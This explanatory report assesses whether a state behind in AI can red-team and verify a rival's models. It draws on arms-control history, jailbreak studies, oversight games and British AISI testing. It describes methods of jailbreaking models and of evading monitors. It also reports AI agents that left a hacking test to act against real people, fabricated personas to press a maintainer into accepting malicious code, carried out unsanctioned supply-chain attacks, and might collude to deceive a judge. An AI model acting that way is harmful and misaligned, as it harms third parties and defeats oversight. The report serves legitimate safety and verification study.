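For a government deciding whether to sign or stay in an agreement, a null result is meaningful if it could change the decision, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory, under which a government should accept a model only when the odds of a flaw are below 1/L, where accepting an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, a null result at a power of 0.9 lowers the odds of a flaw to one to ten, which is enough if a miss is less than ten times as bad as a needless delay. At a power of 0.3, it is enough only if a miss is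 less than about one and a half times as bad. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the testers need a power above 0.99.

Governments had this argument for decades over nuclear weapons, mostly without formal calculations. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

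In the 1970s the American standard was "adequate" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Carter administration conceded that some Soviet cheating on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, might go undetected. The administration maintained that any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance would be discovered in time for a response. In a paper for a mock Senate hearing, published in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), the academics Milburn and Watman defined adequacy as making "the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation".

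Milburn and Watman also explained how mediocre detection could be enough to catch a secret missile deployment. The Soviets would have to hide the missile's development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 0.5 chance of detecting each stage, its chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. This calculation holds only if the four chances are independent. A red team that tries four kinds of attack has less reason to assume independence, because a model that resists one may well resist the others for the same reason.

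The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter test that emphasizes on-site inspection. The official definition was less strict than that description suggests. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, gave it in a December 1987 speech defending the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He said the aim was to be sure the other side had not gone beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) contains the text of the speech.

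Nitze said this did not guarantee that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of that, and the United States didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing, and the missiles were of little military use without testing, trained troops and maintained bases.

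The two standards are more alike than their names suggest, since both allow small violations to go unnoticed but require inspectors to catch big ones early. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies Nitze's definition to AI and adds that weaker checks can still discourage cheating if the cheater is unsure how likely it is to be caught. Such checks would deter less if the host could watch the inspectors work and see how weak the checks were.

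Some uncertainty is worth tolerating partly because the alternative may be worse. A White House statement, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, cited a Senate committee's finding that without SALT II the Soviets would be free to conceal more, which could make monitoring harder. Samore (2018), in *North Korean verification*, thought some uncertainty might be acceptable if it meant eliminating North Korea's nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly argue that good verification of AI means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that governments can't ignore the worst cases when a technology is this consequential, and note that fear of a Soviet first strike never really left American planning. But uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities also does harm. On this view, even a modest test is worth having if it narrows the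 range of things a government has to fear.

One objection is that a single missed flaw in a powerful model may be decisive. Unlike a hidden INF missile, a flaw needs no crews, tests or base. Every copy of the model has it, and it may work the first time someone triggers it. Two of Daley's points support this objection, although they concern a treaty on large training runs. The first is that a big enough lead in AI might give one side a lasting advantage, leaving no chance to restore the balance later. The second is that inspectors get no advance warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

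The reply holds for some flaws. Nobody can recall published weights, and the first sign of a hidden aim in a very capable model could be the harm it causes. The reply is less convincing for a jailbreak in a model that people can reach only through its developer's servers. If the visitors miss the jailbreak and somebody else finds it two months later, the developer can still patch or withdraw the model, and the governments may well have met Nitze's standard of detection in time to respond.

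But if testers must never miss anything, the reply counts against every red team, including the leading state's. Suppose the leading state's testers have a 95% chance of detecting a particular flaw if it exists, the lagging state's have a 60% chance, and both start from even odds that it exists. The chance that the flaw exists is then 5% if the leading state's testers find nothing and 29% if the lagging state's find nothing. A government that tolerates a 30% risk could accept either report, and one that insists on 1% should accept neither. The lag changes the decision only for a government whose limit falls between 5% and 29%.

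## Automated attacks by weaker models on stronger ones

If an attacking model must be close to the target's level to probe it effectively, weaker models should mostly fail against stronger ones, and fail more often as the gap widens. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairings.

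The 29 targets included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of spring 2025. Each attacker tried to make its target comply with the first 50 entries in HarmBench, a public set of requests that models should refuse, and had up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers used four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. They first removed the attacker models' tendency to refuse, as a state could with a downloaded model.

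More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered about a hundred fewer attacker-target pairings and called these patterns laws. "Trends" is safer, because the patterns describe a particular set of models and four attack methods.

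Attackers' success also correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. That makes sense if talking a model into something is mostly persuasion. But models that do well in psychology usually do well in physics too, so the correlation can't show that knowing psychology is what helps. If it does help, a country's lag in coding or hacking may be the wrong measure of how well it can red-team, and its testers might do better with an attacker that is good at persuasion, even if it is mediocre at mathematics.

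### How fast success falls as the gap grows

Panfilov and colleagues fit a curve to each target's results. The curve uses the logit of a score p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's, so it is negative when the attacker is weaker. For the median target,

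logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap + 0.79.

An attacker that scores 80% gets 4 answers right for each wrong one, while a target that scores 92% gets 11.5, almost three times as many. The gap between them is about −1. Each further unit that the attacker falls behind cuts the attack's odds of success to just under a fifth of their previous value. The curve has the same S-shape as the one CAISI uses for models and tasks, with the target model in place of the task.

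| Attacker's score, if the target scores 92% | Gap | Success on a single request | At least one success in 50 independent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0 | 69% | over 99% |
| 80% | −1 | 28% | over 99% |
| 61% | −2 | 6.5% | 96% |
| 36% | −3 | 1.2% | 46% |

The sign of the constant is uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues give it as −0.79, but most of the constants they list for individual targets are positive (0.73 for o3 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), which fits only if the formula subtracts −0.79. Adding it instead would give success rates of 31% at equality, 7% at a gap of −1 and 1.4% at −2, as if every attacker were about 0.9 units further behind. The chance of at least one success in 50 would then be 98% at −1 and 51% at −2. On either reading, an attacker clearly weaker than its target can still succeed some of the time.

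But the 50 requests are not fully independent, since a model may resist many of them for the same reason. If they are equivalent to only five independent requests, the chance of at least one success is 81% at a gap of −1, 28% at −2 and 6% at −3.

The one success might also be of little use. HarmBench covers many kinds of harm, but two governments with an agreement about pathogens would care only about the few requests that concern pathogens. The third column of the table is the relevant one for a single request of that kind, and a weak attacker does badly there.

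The formula also gives a rough idea of what a weaker tester's null result implies about a stronger attacker. Suppose a team tries 50 independent requests and all of them fail. The team can then be 95% confident that its own success rate against this model is below about 6%. If its attacking model is equal to the target, the same limit applies to any attacker equal to the target. If its model trails the target by one unit, an equal attacker could still break up to 26% of requests, and if it trails by two, up to 66%.

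The team could make up for this by making more attempts. At a gap of −2 it would need about 1,500 independent failures, instead of 50, to show that an equal attacker would break no more than 6%. At 25 attempts per request, that is about 38,000 attempts, which software could make quickly if the host allowed it. But there may not be 1,500 distinct ways of asking for help with a pathogen. The calculation also assumes a slope of 1.73, which is a median, and the team could not know the slope for a new model without stronger attackers to fit it with.

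### Applying the formula to countries

MMLU-Pro no longer separates the best models well because they all score close to the top. Two models that score 90% and 92% are only a quarter of a unit apart, and the formula predicts that the weaker one will break 59% of requests. Yet two such models can be far apart on long tasks, as Kimi K3 and the best American models were. Errors in the exam also make the gap look smaller. If 5% of the answer key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, only half a unit above a model at 92%. A state that calculated its gap this way would probably underestimate how far it is behind the frontier.

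The targets are also old by now, and safeguards have changed. An Italian institute, AI4I (2026), attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with some of the same families of methods. The most effective family succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Against the median target of 2025, attackers would have to be 1.6 and 2 units behind to have success rates that low. AI4I's attackers may have been that weak, but Anthropic may also have improved its safeguards faster than its models' exam scores. AI4I also counted an apparent success only if a majority of three judge models confirmed it, which removed borderline cases that a single judge might have let through.

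Even at a 6.1% success rate, 50 independent requests would produce at least one success 96% of the time. Success rates also vary by topic. Against Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded on up to 27.6% of requests related to child safety and 16.6% of those on cybersecurity. A government worried mainly about hacking would want the cybersecurity figure, because the average of 11.5% understates that risk.

How hard a target is to break depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, Meta's early Llama models resisted attacks more than their modest capability scores would predict. A developer can train a weak model to refuse many requests, or release a strong one with few safeguards. Across many models, resistance may rise with capability partly because the companies with the best models also spend the most on safety. If so, the capability gap between attacker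 and target matters less than it appears to, and a leading state's model could be easy to break despite its lead.

A state could also make more attempts than the 25 that Panfilov and colleagues allowed. Success generally rises with the number of attempts, so their limit understates what a well-funded team would achieve. The most capable attacker is also not always the best use of a budget. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* compares a small model that sends very many queries with a larger model that sends fewer, probably better ones for the same money. Anthropic's forecasts were right about the better option 79% of the time in settings where the choice mattered.

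The attackers in the 600 pairings were general-purpose models with their refusals removed. Training a model specifically to attack can make up for a lot of missing general ability. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with only a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, that were trained by trial and error and jailbroke much larger models. Exam scores are a poor measure of how dangerous such attackers are to a target, and a formula based on those scores would badly underestimate them.

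Some attacks even work better on stronger models, because a weak model can't follow them well enough for them to work. Results also depend heavily on the type of attack. *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks and 24.7% of conversational attacks succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to one of the 2025 targets, the rates were 18% and 73%. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was about 35 percentage points lower in conversation than in a single message.

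A lagging state that tried only single messages on GPT-5.4 would underestimate the model's vulnerability by a factor of nine, and a better attacking model might not have helped. Results also depend on the target's settings. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by 45 points. A host that wanted a clean report could let inspectors test the model with reasoning on and sell it with reasoning off.

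### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, studied how reasoning affects a model's ability to jailbreak other models. They gave four reasoning models one set of instructions and no further guidance. Each attacker held conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models, trying to get answers to 70 forbidden requests. Judge models scored the answers for harm, and only answers with the highest score counted as jailbreaks.

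The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, but it counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a jailbreak, which happened for 68 of the 70 requests. A typical pairing had a much lower success rate.

DeepSeek-R1 obtained a jailbreak on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. These figures, too, count a request if any of the nine targets was jailbroken. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. These failures had little to do with general knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 had a milder problem. After succeeding, it tended to recognise the jailbreak and withdraw, citing safety. A state could probably train these habits out of an open-weight model.

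As a control, the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. On a random subset of the requests, only four of the targets' 900 replies received the highest harm score. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two started with much the same knowledge, and R1's training in reasoning most likely explains the difference. A lagging state therefore needs an attacker model that can plan, and several such models are available to download.

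The targets differed just as widely. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o, 34% against o4-mini, 33% against Llama 3.1 70B and 3% (two requests out of 70) against Claude 4 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 was older and less capable than DeepSeek-V3, yet attackers succeeded against it far less often. This fits the outliers Panfilov and colleagues found and suggests a developer's choices about safety training can affect a model's resistance to attack more than a generation of progress in capability does.

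DeepSeek-R1's attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet come close to the situation of a state a few months behind. R1 came out in January 2025 and Claude 4 Sonnet in May, a lag similar to some current estimates for China. R1 and the three other attackers together succeeded on at most two of the 70 requests against Claude, but on 24 against o4-mini, which was released in April. A lag of three or four months was therefore compatible with almost complete failure against one company's model and a useful number of findings against another's.

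The study provides less evidence about larger gaps, because most of its models belonged to roughly the same generation. Hagendorff and colleagues expect each new generation to become better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. A lagging state's models would therefore close the gap to any particular target over time. If its testers find nothing in an American model in January, they can try again in July with an attacker that has caught up. A second null result would be stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but the later test could not prevent harm in the intervening months.

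Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence on ten of the requests by attaching a fixed safety reminder to every message the targets received. DeepSeek-R1 then obtained jailbreaks with only five of 900 prompts. The attacker had no chance to adapt to the change, so the reminder might not keep working for long, though it might last through a two-week inspection. A host could add one just before the visitors arrived and remove it when they left.

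### Agents that search for new attacks

Attackers that hold conversations are limited by their skill at persuasion. *Claudini* (2026) instead uses AI agents to invent and test attack algorithms. These algorithms require white-box access to the target because they use its weights to find inputs that make it comply.

The researchers tested the new algorithms on two open-weight models. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which OpenAI released for checking content against a safety policy, the best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while existing methods succeeded on less than 50%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to ignore malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, the success rate was 100%, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

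The agents had developed their methods on unrelated models, using a practice task with no harmful content, and the methods still worked on Meta-SecAlign. This is promising for a lagging state, whose engineers could develop algorithms at home on open-weight models and bring them to an inspection as finished software. The software would work equally well whatever the country's general AI ability. The engineers could also use algorithms that researchers elsewhere had published.

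The experiment does not show that weak agents can break strong models, though, because the targets had 20 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. A state's lag could also still hold it back, because inventing algorithms takes long stretches of coding and experiment, where open-weight models trail most. Testers with only black-box access would also have little direct use for the finished algorithm.

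If an attacker has a model's weights, computing power may matter more than cleverness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) measured how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a set success rate as the defender uses more to train the model to resist. Across the models studied, which had between 7.6 million and 6.7 billion parameters, attackers gained more from additional computing power than defenders did, although the trend suggested that larger models might eventually favour the defence. A lagging state with enough chips would be better suited to a contest of computing power than to one of model capability.

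For jailbreaks, the first premise is too strong. A better attacking model helps, and one that is two or three units behind the target will fail on most requests. But a state that attacks with the best open-weight models is probably close enough to the frontier that other factors matter more, such as how well the developer has trained the target, which kinds of attack the testers try and whether they have its weights. A null result from such a state is weak evidence mainly because current attacks miss many jailbreaks, a problem the leading state's own testers also face.

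### When the weaker model has to catch the stronger one

In some tests, the target model tries to hide something from the tester, such as a flaw in a program or a secret plan. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to evade another, the Guard.

In Mafia, five Guards try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard picks the one it believes. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard audits it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates and decides who wins.

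Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for its play as Guard and another for its play as Houdini. If these are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then compared the ratings with each model's general Elo, a rating from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is good enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once further ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much better at everything else.

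The steeper the slope of the middle part, the more a gap in general ability lowers the weaker side's chance of winning. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, and the Houdini's general rating then rises by 400 points while the Guard's stays the same. If the Houdini's skill at the game doesn't depend on general ability, the Guard still wins half the time. If the Houdini gains half a point of skill for each general point, the Guard wins 24% of the time, and if it gains a full point, 9%. A lagging state is in the Guard's position whenever its rival releases a better model, and how far its win rate falls depends on the task.

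The effect of general ability differed across the four games. In Debate, better general ability made models better judges on most of the question sets but did not make them more persuasive debaters. The pattern was similar in Wargames, where escape attempts succeeded about as often whichever model made them. In Mafia, both roles improved, but the Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did.

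Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points: 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Wargames had the lowest rate even though stronger Houdinis were no better at it, because Houdinis started with an advantage and weak Guards performed poorly. The task can therefore matter more than the gap, and inspectors would do well to choose tasks that favour them from the start.

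A gap of 400 points is so large that users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven, and the best Chinese and American models are almost certainly much closer. If the gap were 100 points and each point of general ability brought a full point of skill at the task, the success rate of an evenly matched Guard would drop only from 50% to 36%. The calculated figures are too generous to a lagging state in one respect, because in the calculation the Guard can work through a chain of intermediate models, each of which checks the next and is then trusted to check a stronger one. A state with no models above its own level would have to borrow the stronger models in that chain, quite possibly from the country it was inspecting.

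The Debate result also depends on two strong debaters that actually oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead collude to deceive the judge. If a host supplied both debaters, the visitors would have to rule out collusion before relying on the outcome.

Backdoor Code is the game that looks most like an inspection, but its low estimate of 10% is hard to interpret. The estimate comes from extending a trend, since even the strongest Houdinis barely passed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards in the games actually played. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked; their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard. The backdoors were also simple, often obvious to a human reader, and each sat in a single short program. A developer hiding something from foreign inspectors would test its backdoor first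 and could spread it over many files, so the game shows little about how a weaker auditor would cope.

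## Human experts and institutes that have no frontier model of their own

In all of these experiments, models did the attacking. People attack models too, and many of the most successful work for organisations that have never trained a frontier model. The nearest thing to a lagging state's red team is AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. It belongs to a government that builds no frontier models, and it has tested the leading American companies' models since November 2023. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.)

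AISI began work quickly. According to its progress reports, it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had already begun testing models before release. By May its technical team had more than 30 people. But it recruited its leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and few lagging states have comparable institutions to recruit from.

### The British institute's record

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI's staff tested safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of forbidden requests. They found one in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

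AISI also compared how long its experts needed to break the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. But some recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and a model that took hours to break on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects.

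The 2026 results are mostly about hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final fix.

In July, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next model. OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and further safeguards cut that to zero. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of their testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, seemingly without reducing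 the model's skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

Two governments trying to agree on how easy a jailbreak must be to count as a flaw could measure this in expert time, but the time depends on the expert. AISI thinks a novice would have needed far longer than its own staff to develop the seven-hour attack. If a lagging state's team works four times more slowly than AISI's, a model that AISI can jailbreak in seven hours would take that team 28, and the state's government would think the model much better protected than it is. The team could correct for some of this by comparing its times with those of more experienced testers on the same open-weight model.

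### What the developers gave it

AISI did not work with a customer's access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what it received for tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet released
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitoring models that look for dangerous content
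- the option of having individual safeguards switched off, so that AISI could attack the others separately
- accounts that OpenAI's enforcement system would not ban.

The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom configurations in response to what AISI found. AISI's team of red-teamers and biosecurity specialists produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. OpenAI says the access and AISI's expertise together exposed failures that malicious users would have struggled to find, but it does not say how many of the reports depended on the access.

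For GPT-5.6, AISI again saw the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies, and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. Classifiers are smaller models that screen a conversation for forbidden content. OpenAI calls this grey-box access because it lies between black-box and white-box access.

A rival's team might get none of it. Britain is a close ally of the United States, and OpenAI describes these arrangements as voluntary work with "allied governments". Some items on the list would be easy for a host to grant. Suspending bans for two weeks gives away no secrets, and without it the visitors might quickly lose their accounts. Other items are much harder to share. Anyone who reads the monitor's reasoning learns how to get past it and could use that knowledge at home, and a model without guardrails is itself a hacking tool. A host would have decent reasons to refuse both,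 and refusal would reduce the visitors' detection power however skilled they were.

The British arrangement also relied on a host that wanted to hear about its flaws. AISI reported a problem, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. A host under inspection could quickly block each reported jailbreak and claim to have fixed the underlying problem. Inspectors would need the right to test the final version, and AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 suggests that even friendly testers don't always get to do so.

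CAISI, the American testing body, also has no frontier model of its own. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, these could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's protections made the vulnerabilities useless, but it then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

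CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. This weakens the first premise, because testers with access to the target already have one model at its level. But the target may refuse to help, or the host may forbid it. A tester looking for hidden aims in the target would also be unwise to rely on its help.

### The July 2026 test

During a routine hacking test, AISI discovered by accident that AI agents had left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and the developers' hacking classifiers were off so that the models would show their full ability. Agents left the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 actions against real people and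 organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are uncertain because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

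AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without prompting. It could see this only because it had the models with their filters off and ran them on its own systems with an open internet connection. Anthropic seems very unlikely to give a Chinese team Mythos 5 on those terms. The test's findings are also in some doubt, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

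The test was not designed to look for this behaviour, which began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI had already had a warning. According to OpenAI's July 9 system card, GPT-5.6 had responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off an alert at AISI. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as the models improved.

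A lag in AI could also make it harder for a testing team to contain the model, which may be better at hacking than any its engineers have handled. AISI had years of practice and still depended on a stranger's refusal to accept a piece of code. If an American model had attacked a real company while Chinese inspectors were testing it, the two governments would have had to work out whether the model or the inspectors were to blame.

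AISI then studied the same behaviour deliberately. On September 28, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI tested many other situations. But testers from a country with no comparable model had found a specific way the new model behaved worse than its predecessors.

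### Public contests

AISI is a small professional team with unusual access. Contests show what large numbers of people can do with far less.

Anthropic twice invited outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs against a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of a prototype, and Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week in February 2025. That spring the security company Gray Swan, with AISI's involvement, ran a competition to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran another contest for *The Attacker Moves Second*, against defences that other researchers had published.

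| Contest | People | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype | 183 | over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 hours | four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's agent competition | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | over 60,000 successes, with all 22 agents breaking rules |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | over 500 | $20,000 in prizes | contestants beat every defence they faced |

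Anthropic's two trials took a similar number of hours, but testers failed to break the prototype and broke the public version within a week. The prototype was probably harder to break because it refused many harmless questions as well as harmful ones, which also made it impractical to sell. The public version was more permissive, so a government that applied the prototype's result to it would have been wrong.

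The public demonstration also shows how much a red team's results depend on its members. Only four of the 339 participants passed every level. A team of ten drawn at random from them would have had an 11% chance of including any of the four, and it would take a team of 54 to raise that chance to 50%. Real teams choose their members, so they should do better. A state with few experienced jailbreakers would still be more likely to miss the rare person who can get through, and it might not realize that it had.

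In Gray Swan's competition, about one attempt in 30 succeeded, and most of the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Any state could therefore have made the agents of early 2025 break their rules just by trying repeatedly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports tests of 12 research defences. The inventors of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The inventors had mainly tested with fixed sets of known attacks, which is why they had found so few that worked. A leading company's full set of safeguards is a harder target than these research defences.

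Since the trials, professionals have continued to break Anthropic's classifiers. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's red-teaming, says the team found and reported several attacks on the classifiers and worked with Anthropic on fixes. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to SecurityWeek, claims that someone had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with prompts alone appeared soon after it went on sale in June 2026, and Anthropic disputed them.

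### Who can judge the answers

Disputes like the one over Fable 5 are partly about what should count as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since opened a public programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking with the model, and published a draft scale for grading them from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have, works on more kinds of task, takes less effort to turn into an attack and is easier for others to discover.

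Scoring a jailbreak on the scale takes subject expertise. If a jailbroken model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, the jailbreak scores lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Testers without such an expert can't tell that case from a much worse one. Testers also need to know what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same output today would score zero because every scanner detects it. A team unfamiliar with the newest tools could therefore grade a jailbreak too severely.

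A computer can check much of a model's hacking output by running the exploit, but biological output is harder to check. AISI scores laboratory protocols out of ten with the help of model judges, and it has had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores. It warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

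Automated scoring can also overrate an answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra, gave one of the model's answers on a sensitive biology task full marks on both criteria, which no model had achieved before. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and questioned its efficiency and reliability, leaving it unclear whether the answer would work in practice.

A biology PhD may not be enough to judge a model's answers. People with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, so a general biologist would often be marking answers to questions they would have got wrong. Specialists in the relevant fields, and laboratories where they can check the answers, are scarcer.

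These specialists are not concentrated in the countries that lead in AI. Russia, India and South Africa all have maximum-containment laboratories for dangerous pathogens. Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all designed nuclear weapons, while South Korea, which is stronger in AI than most of them, has not. Even OpenAI is short of this knowledge. To prepare for future models that may be more dangerous in biology than Astra, it held a two-day workshop with 25 leading scientists and biosecurity experts. It also says it works with AISI and CAISI partly to gain access to governments' national-security expertise. In some fields, a lagging state's inspectors might know more about the danger than the people who built the model.

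Britain is an unusually favourable case because it has its own nuclear weapons and, at Porton Down, a government laboratory that has studied chemical and biological weapons for decades. AISI's record is good evidence of what Russia or China could do with similar access, but weaker evidence of what a country that lacks both the models and the laboratories could do.

When an inspector with nuclear expertise marks an answer about warhead design as dangerous, the mark confirms that the answer is right. The United States, Russia and China already know how to build warheads, but most of the company's engineers do not, and they would see the report. Inspectors could reveal less by reporting one overall verdict on a large batch of answers, but the company would then have trouble finding out what to fix.

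### Are people losing ground?

Panfilov and colleagues expected human attackers to become less effective as models pull ahead of them. AISI's results showed little sign of this until the summer of 2026. The time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to hours by 2025, and it was still hours for the much more capable GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests concerned biology and the later ones hacking.

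The human contest with Gray Swan gave a similar result. AISI compared how well models resisted the contest's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. It adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its defences have not improved as quickly as its capabilities.

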